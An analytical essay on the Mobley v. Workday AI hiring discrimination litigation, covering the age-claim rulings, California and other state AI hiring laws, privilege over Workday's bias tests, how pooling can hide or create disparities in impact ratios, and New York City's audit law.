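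Workday also argued that *Rabin* no longer carried weight as precedent because it had rested on deference to the EEOC. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts had to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

Judge Lin rejected both arguments on 6 March 2026. HR Dive (2026) reports that she held *Rabin* had not depended on deference. She added that *Loper Bright* still allows a court to be persuaded by an agency's view under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), and that she found the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive. The passages of *Rabin* that AARP quotes support her. The judge in *Rabin* said that the statute's language, read with the Supreme Court's cases, "makes plain" that applicants can sue, and turned to the agency only for confirmation. The agency view also dates back to 1968, months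 after the Act became law, when the Labor Department said that neutral tests given before hiring had to be reasonably necessary for the work.

The EEOC might now abandon that view, as it has abandoned much else on disparate impact. Judge Lin's ruling would still rest on her reading of the text, but it would lose some support, because an agency's view is more persuasive under *Skidmore* when it has been consistent over time.

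AARP also pointed out that *Loper Bright* left earlier decisions based on *Chevron* in place. This argument is weaker than it looks because one district judge's decision does not bind another, so *Rabin* had no binding force to preserve.

Workday also noted that bills to add applicants to the ADEA had failed since 2017. Judge Lin replied that the Supreme Court has rightly rejected similar arguments, since a bill can fail because Congress opposes it, because members think the law already covers applicants, or because they run out of time. Representative Sylvia Garcia, who introduced such a bill in 2025, says that the ADEA always protected job seekers and that *Villarreal* and *Kleber* created a "legal loophole".

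In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing (2026) thought the March order changed very little, called Workday's arguments "sketchy", and guessed that the company was fighting everything to delay the case. That is too dismissive of the argument about applicants, which two full appeals courts have accepted. Workday had good reason to raise it, if only to preserve it for appeal.

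Workday tried to appeal at once. Federal law allows a mid-case appeal only if the trial judge certifies that it raises a controlling and seriously disputed question of law and may end the litigation sooner. Judge Lin refused to certify the appeal in early July 2026. According to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026), she held that an appeal would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation", with the collective already provisionally certified, discovery under way and a new complaint on file. The other claims would have continued whatever the Ninth Circuit decided about age. Her refusal was about timing, so it does not make the March ruling any more secure.

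The Ninth Circuit has not decided whether applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA, and it could still reverse Judge Lin after a final judgment. A reversal would leave the collective with no claim, because it relies only on the ADEA. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with her, the appeals courts would be divided, which would give the Supreme Court a reason to take the case.

The division already matters to the motion to decertify. If members of the collective had to sue alone, those living in Georgia or Illinois would face *Villarreal* or *Kleber* in their home federal courts. To avoid those decisions, they would have to sue Workday in California.

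### How California law reaches the vendor

California's statute, FEHA, gives the plaintiffs a partial fallback. The legislature has declared that people may use disparate impact to prove age discrimination, so losing under the ADEA would not end the state age claim.

In March, Judge Lin dismissed the FEHA claims because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough connection to California, but she allowed them to amend their complaint. The new complaint alleged that Workday designs, develops, maintains and controls its tools from its California headquarters, and that at least one affected applicant had sought jobs in the state. Workday replied that California law could not apply to people elsewhere. According to Law360's case summaries, Judge Lin called Workday's position "odd" at a hearing on 15 June, saying that it would apparently subject the company to "the laws of all 50 states and countries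 around the world".

A week later, on 22 June 2026, she let the claims proceed. According to Maatman and colleagues, she reasoned that a state does not apply its law outside its borders when it regulates wrongful conduct inside them, even if the injured person lives elsewhere. An Ohio applicant rejected by an Ohio employer could therefore have a FEHA claim against Workday, even if California law does not apply to the employer.

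The ruling relies on the plaintiffs' allegations about where the screening takes place, which they still have to prove. The location may be hard to determine if engineers in several states maintain the software and each customer configures it from its own offices. The reasoning also would not cover a vendor that runs everything from Texas, at least for jobs and applicants with no tie to California.

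The June order also removed some of what the plaintiffs had added. Judge Lin dismissed a race claim by Faithlinh Rowe, who is Asian American, because the earlier complaint had covered only Black applicants and Rowe had not asked permission to widen it. She struck the ordinary-employer theory for the same reason. She kept Jill Hughes's disability claim, which she had dismissed in March for lack of facts. The plaintiffs now allege that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave and then rate the applicant lower.

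### What the states have enacted

California's Civil Rights Council included a version of the agent theory in rules that took effect in October 2025. According to Chang, the rules count as an agent anyone who takes on, for an employer, work that employers have traditionally done themselves, even if they use automated software to do it. A vendor that screens applicants can fit that definition, and the employer remains liable too. The rules allow claims based on disparate impact without proof of intent.

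Connecticut's SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed on 27 May 2026, is aimed at employers. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since 1 October 2026 an employer sued for discrimination cannot defend itself by citing its use of an automated tool. The rule covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in the decision. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence of bias testing, but testing does not guarantee the employer protection.

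Mills overstates the effect of this provision in calling it the strictest employer-liability provision in any state, since employers already had no such defence to a federal disparate-impact claim. The Connecticut provision makes that explicit, but whether disparate impact alone is enough for liability depends on the state's existing discrimination law. As Mills describes it, the provision also creates no liability for vendors.

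Colorado passed a more ambitious law, then retreated from it before it took effect. Its 2024 AI Act required vendors and the employers using their tools to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unequal impact. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act, so a rejected applicant could not have sued under it. The legislature postponed the start from February to the end of June 2026, and on 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Mills says that vendors and employers still owe reasonable care, but he gives the original start date as if it had held and does not distinguish the two versions. His account is therefore weak evidence of who is liable under the new law, or whether unequal impact is enough to make them liable.

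Illinois's HB 3773, in effect since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect, regardless of intent. New Jersey's civil rights division adopted rules in December 2025 that make employers liable for disparate impact, including when automated tools cause it. Texas, by contrast, requires intent to discriminate. Its law covers both developers and users of AI and provides that disparate impact alone does not prove intent.

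### Whether *Mobley* shaped these laws

The argument that *Mobley* influenced state law relies mostly on California, but California's rule more likely came from two other sources. Regulators there had published a draft covering outside vendors in March 2022, eleven months before Mobley sued, and the California Supreme Court ruled on the direct liability of agents in *Raines* in 2023. Chang observes that the state's definition of an agent closely tracks Judge Lin's reasoning and that the Council finalised it after her July 2024 order, but he himself describes the *Mobley* court and the Council as independent drafters.

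The dates also make it less likely that *Mobley* influenced the laws in Colorado and Illinois. Colorado enacted its first AI Act in May 2024 and the Illinois legislature passed its bill the same month, both before the agent ruling. Connecticut acted late enough to have learned from the case, but its provision concerns employers' defences and does not change vendors' liability. Texas rejected the theory on which *Mobley* depends.

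Legislators have at least known about the case. The Wisconsin legislature's website holds a copy of the July 2024 order among the papers for a study meeting that October, though this doesn't show that the ruling changed a bill. Neither Chang nor Mills names a sponsor, regulator or lobbyist who drew on *Mobley* in writing any of these laws. There is clearer evidence of influence in the other direction, from California's *Raines* decision to Judge Lin's June 2026 order.

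### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has also challenged the states' power to legislate in this area. Executive Order 14281 directed officials to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed another order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

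An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the administration needs an act of Congress or a court ruling. Title VII makes a favourable ruling harder to get because it expressly preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something it forbids. Title VII also contains a disparate-impact rule of its own, which weakens the argument the administration could make that state disparate-impact rules fall under that exception by pressing employers to favour some groups over others. In late November 2026, Mills wrote that there was still no federal AI hiring law and that employers faced a patchwork of state and local requirements.

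## Bias audits as evidence

Whichever of these laws applies, the plaintiffs have to show that Workday's tools produce worse results for a protected group. To do that, they need to know how a large number of applicants scored, whether employers advanced them, and which groups they belong to. Workday has run its own bias tests, and its customers' accounts contain applicants' records. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who decides disputes over evidence in the case, refused to make Workday produce either the tests or the records.

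The plaintiffs first asked for Workday's internal audits and applicant-flow data (records of who applied, how the tool scored them and whether they advanced) in 2025. On 19 May of that year, Beeler ordered both sides to file briefs on the request. The plaintiffs never filed their brief, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its January 2026 order on their delays. They filed a new motion for the material on 20 April 2026.

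### Why the tests are privileged

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks a lawyer's advice. Under *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), it does not protect the facts that the client and lawyer discuss. The plaintiffs argued that Workday's test data and code are unprotected facts. They said that data scientists write the code, and that putting a lawyer in charge of a data file does not turn technical work into legal advice.

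Beeler sided with Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that she accepted that lawyers had curated the data, that the testing was for legal advice rather than business, and that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. This was "more than mere direction" by lawyers, so the data, code and results were privileged.

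According to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from the law firm Houston Harbaugh, she found *Suboh v. BellSouth* (2004) more useful than *Upjohn*. In *Suboh*, a federal court in Georgia held that the raw data behind a statistical analysis is not privileged. A lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to analyse it can be privileged, because they may reveal the lawyer's thinking.

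That reasoning applies better to the choice of data than to the results. The jobs and groups that Workday's lawyers chose to compare may well reveal their concerns. The order also protects the results, even though a finding that one group scored lower would mostly show how the software behaved.

The privilege has limits. Houston Harbaugh cites *United States v. Richey* (2011), where the Ninth Circuit held that materials prepared for submission to the tax authorities were not privileged. A lawyer's involvement does not by itself make a document privileged. Favro, in *AI Governance*, contrasts *Mobley* with a copyright case against OpenAI, where the court treated a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs as a business document despite counsel's apparent involvement.

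The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had waived the privilege, partly by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler held that mentioning "the mere existence" of the tests outside the litigation was not a waiver. The plaintiffs further argued that Workday had failed to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024 and had given test data on HiredScore's Spotlight to an outside auditor, but neither argument changed the outcome. However, if Workday cites favourable results in court to show that its tools are fair, it risks having to disclose the data behind them.

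### Who controls the applicants' records

A party to a federal lawsuit must produce relevant material in its "possession, custody, or control". Beeler interpreted control as a legal right to obtain the material on demand. Under Workday's standard contract, the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). The contract lets Workday disclose customer data when the law requires it, and the plaintiffs argued that a court order would meet that condition. But customers may go to court to stop a disclosure, and Beeler held that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled the data.

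The plaintiffs could still subpoena the employers. Workday had suggested this by June 2025, according to a Bloomberg Law article excerpted by Seyfarth. Some subpoenaed employers replied that the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to work out the problem together but did not order anyone to produce the records.

She did order Workday to produce the workforce reports it had filed with the EEOC and with the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools for its own hiring, so she considered the reports relevant to what it knew about possible disparities. They are a poor substitute for applicant-flow data because the EEOC report counts only the people Workday employs and omits their ages. A workforce can look balanced even if the software marked down many applicants.

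The plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to overturn the order. She had Workday respond on whether it possesses the customer data, which is a separate question from whether it controls the data. On 24 June 2026 she upheld Beeler's decision as "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law". That standard is deferential, so Lin did not have to decide whether she would have ruled the same way, and the decision does not bind other courts.

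### What is missing from the plaintiffs' proof

Beeler rejected Workday's further objection that the bias tests were irrelevant, finding that they had "probative value" even if they were "not the best evidence" of disparate impact. Better evidence would come from real applicants at Workday's customers, and the plaintiffs have to collect it one employer at a time. They are partly responsible for lacking it, since they had sent no subpoenas by January 2026.

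Workday relied on that gap in November 2026, when it asked Judge Lin to decertify the age collective. It argued mainly that there is no evidence its AI scored or screened most of the members. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026), it added that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data did not include it, and had offered no opinion on causation. This is Workday's description of its opponents' expert, and the plaintiffs' lawyers did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. If the description is right, no statistical analysis supports the age claim yet.

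The 15,000 people who joined the collective can state their own ages, but to find a disparity, an expert also needs the scores of younger people who applied for the same jobs. Graduation years on CVs could roughly indicate age if employers hand over the CVs, though some applicants leave the dates out.

Even if older applicants scored lower, the expert would still have to show that the tool, rather than the employers' own requirements, caused the difference. Workday points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes from employers with and without the challenged features, but this does not settle the question. People join a case like this because employers turned them down, so their accounts would look much the same whether or not the software was biased. A more useful test would compare outcomes for older and younger applicants at one employer before and after it switched a feature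 on.

In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) name *Mobley* among the cases with barriers to evidence. They use "privatization of proof" to mean that a company can demand a justification for access to its evidence while withholding the material needed to provide one. They found 24 proceedings in which a party sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. A court did order disclosure of a similar program's code, and an audit of that code revealed a design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt and could not have been found from the published method.

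*Mobley* fits this pattern only in part. Beeler accepted that the tests were relevant, so the plaintiffs had a justification. They failed because one side's need for material does not allow a court to set aside the other side's attorney-client privilege.

Cen and colleagues also argue that one form of access can often replace another. The plaintiffs might ask to run their own test, for example by submitting pairs of applications to Candidate Skills Match that differ only in graduation year. Such a test would show whether the current software reacts to signs of age, but not what an earlier version did to applicants in 2021.

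The order may also give companies a reason to test in secret. If lawyers run every test, a company can discover a disparity and leave it uncorrected without the people affected seeing the results. A company can also avoid disclosure by never testing. The case for the privilege is that companies will test more honestly if they don't expect to hand the results to the next plaintiff. *Upjohn* rests on similar reasoning about what clients tell their lawyers. Firms that advise employers, including Maatman and colleagues, recommend testing under counsel's direction.

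Neither side of this argument has figures on how companies behave. The defence of the privilege is reasonable where outsiders can get the raw records and run their own tests. It is much weaker in *Mobley*, where the vendor keeps its tests private and its contracts leave the records with hundreds of employers.

### How pooling can hide a disparity

A bias audit usually reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines, which the EEOC now wants to rescind. It is not the legal test for discrimination, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

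The result depends on whose applicants the auditor counts. Suppose two employers use the same tool:

| | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 200 of 800 (25%) | 200 of 800 (25%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 0.87 |

Employer A fails the four-fifths rule badly. Employer B has equal selection rates across racial groups and four times as many applicants, so the pooled figure passes. An audit of the vendor's whole customer base could therefore clear a tool that puts Black applicants at a serious disadvantage at Employer A.

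Pooling can also create a disparity that exists at neither employer if Black and white applicants apply to the two in different proportions. Suppose employer A advances half of its applicants and employer B advances a quarter, regardless of race. If 800 of the 1,000 white applicants but only 200 of the 1,000 Black applicants apply to A, and the rest apply to B, the pooled rates are 45% for white applicants and 30% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67.

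An expert can avoid both errors by comparing applicants within each employer, or preferably within each job, before combining the results. But the samples soon become small. If 5 of 10 white applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants advance, the ratio is again 0.60, but the gap could easily be due to chance. With A's 200 applicants in each group, the gap is about four standard deviations, and courts often regard two or three as too large to attribute to chance. The pooled gap in the table is about two standard deviations, so a court might take it seriously even though it passes the four-fifths rule.

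A single audit figure for all customers would match the *Mobley* plaintiffs' claim that Workday applies one unified policy, but Workday could fairly object that the figure mixes different jobs and settings. Results for each employer would be more reliable, though they might vary enough to support Workday's argument against a collective action.

Even a sound ratio for employer A would not identify which applicants were harmed. Equal rates would have advanced 100 Black applicants instead of 60, but the ratio does not show which 40 of those rejected should have advanced. Barach (2026) makes this point about group measures in general in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*.

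### What New York City makes public

Under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated employment decision tool must tell applicants about the tool and have an independent auditor test it each year. Unlike with a privileged test, the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The summary gives selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not require audits to cover age or disability, so they would not have helped with the age claim in *Mobley*.

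For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead reports how many people in each group scored above the median for the whole sample. This can miss the harm if recruiters look only at the top scores. Suppose they open the 40 highest-scoring applications out of 600. Two groups could be equally likely to score above the median, and so be in the top 300, while one of them is almost absent from the top 40.

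The city's rules let an auditor combine historical data from several employers. An employer may rely on the resulting audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. In the example above, A could give its records to a joint audit and post the ratio of 0.87 without having to publish its own 0.60. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead.

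Some employers post audits of vendors' tools. The trading firm Jump Trading, for example, has an audit of Eightfold's matching model on its website, BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025). The auditor concluded that the testing and results presented to it met the set criteria "in all material respects". This opinion is about how the company did the testing and does not certify that the tool is fair.

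Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance is that employers need not act on the audit results. An employer could post a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool without breaching the law, although applicants could use that ratio as evidence in a discrimination suit.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for these audits from July 2023 to November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers or auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Many applicants' race or sex was missing from the data, and the study found that tools could often fail the four-fifths rule once the analysis accounted for these applicants.

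Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so the small number of audits does not prove that they are breaking it. The law applies when a tool's output is the only basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules a human judgement. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among many. HiredScore says that Spotlight and Fetch fall outside the law but that it audits its systems anyway.

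The state comptroller reviewed the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law and in December 2025 called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

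These findings concern whether employers followed the audit rules, and the potential problems are not findings of discrimination. But the findings mean that an applicant can't assume anyone has checked a posted audit.

### Choosing between a private and a public test

Workday has published one test itself. *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarises an analysis that an outside firm, Secretariat, completed on 20 March 2026. Secretariat looked at six months of applications from US residents for Workday's own jobs in the New York area and found no evidence of disparate impact. It included only the five job profiles with the most applications and left out people who had not given their race or gender.

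The test provides evidence about Spotlight at only one employer and does not cover age. Workday cautions that results may differ elsewhere because jobs, applicants and settings differ. The disclosure includes results, while the fact sheet mentioned only that tests existed. If Workday relied on those results in court, the plaintiffs would have a stronger argument for seeing the underlying data.

A company that wants to keep a test privileged must plan for that from the start, with its lawyers choosing the data and limiting who sees the results. The company can't then use the test to reassure a customer or satisfy a regulator. CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate for the results of any bias testing when they buy a hiring tool. A vendor risks losing the privilege if it shares a privileged test, but if it refuses, the employer has to defend a tool it cannot examine.

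Houston Harbaugh recommends separating testing done for legal advice from testing done for compliance. DLA Piper suggests a privileged review of existing public audits, to fix gaps before a regulator finds them. Running both kinds of testing costs more, and it lets a company choose which results outsiders see. Gerchick and colleagues describe a related risk, "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or models that give the most favourable figures.

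Suppose employer A's lawyers find the ratio of 0.60 in a private test. The company could correct the tool and then commission a public audit, which is what the privilege is meant to encourage. It could also leave the tool unchanged and post the pooled ratio of 0.87, and a rejected applicant would need A's records to discover the lower ratio.
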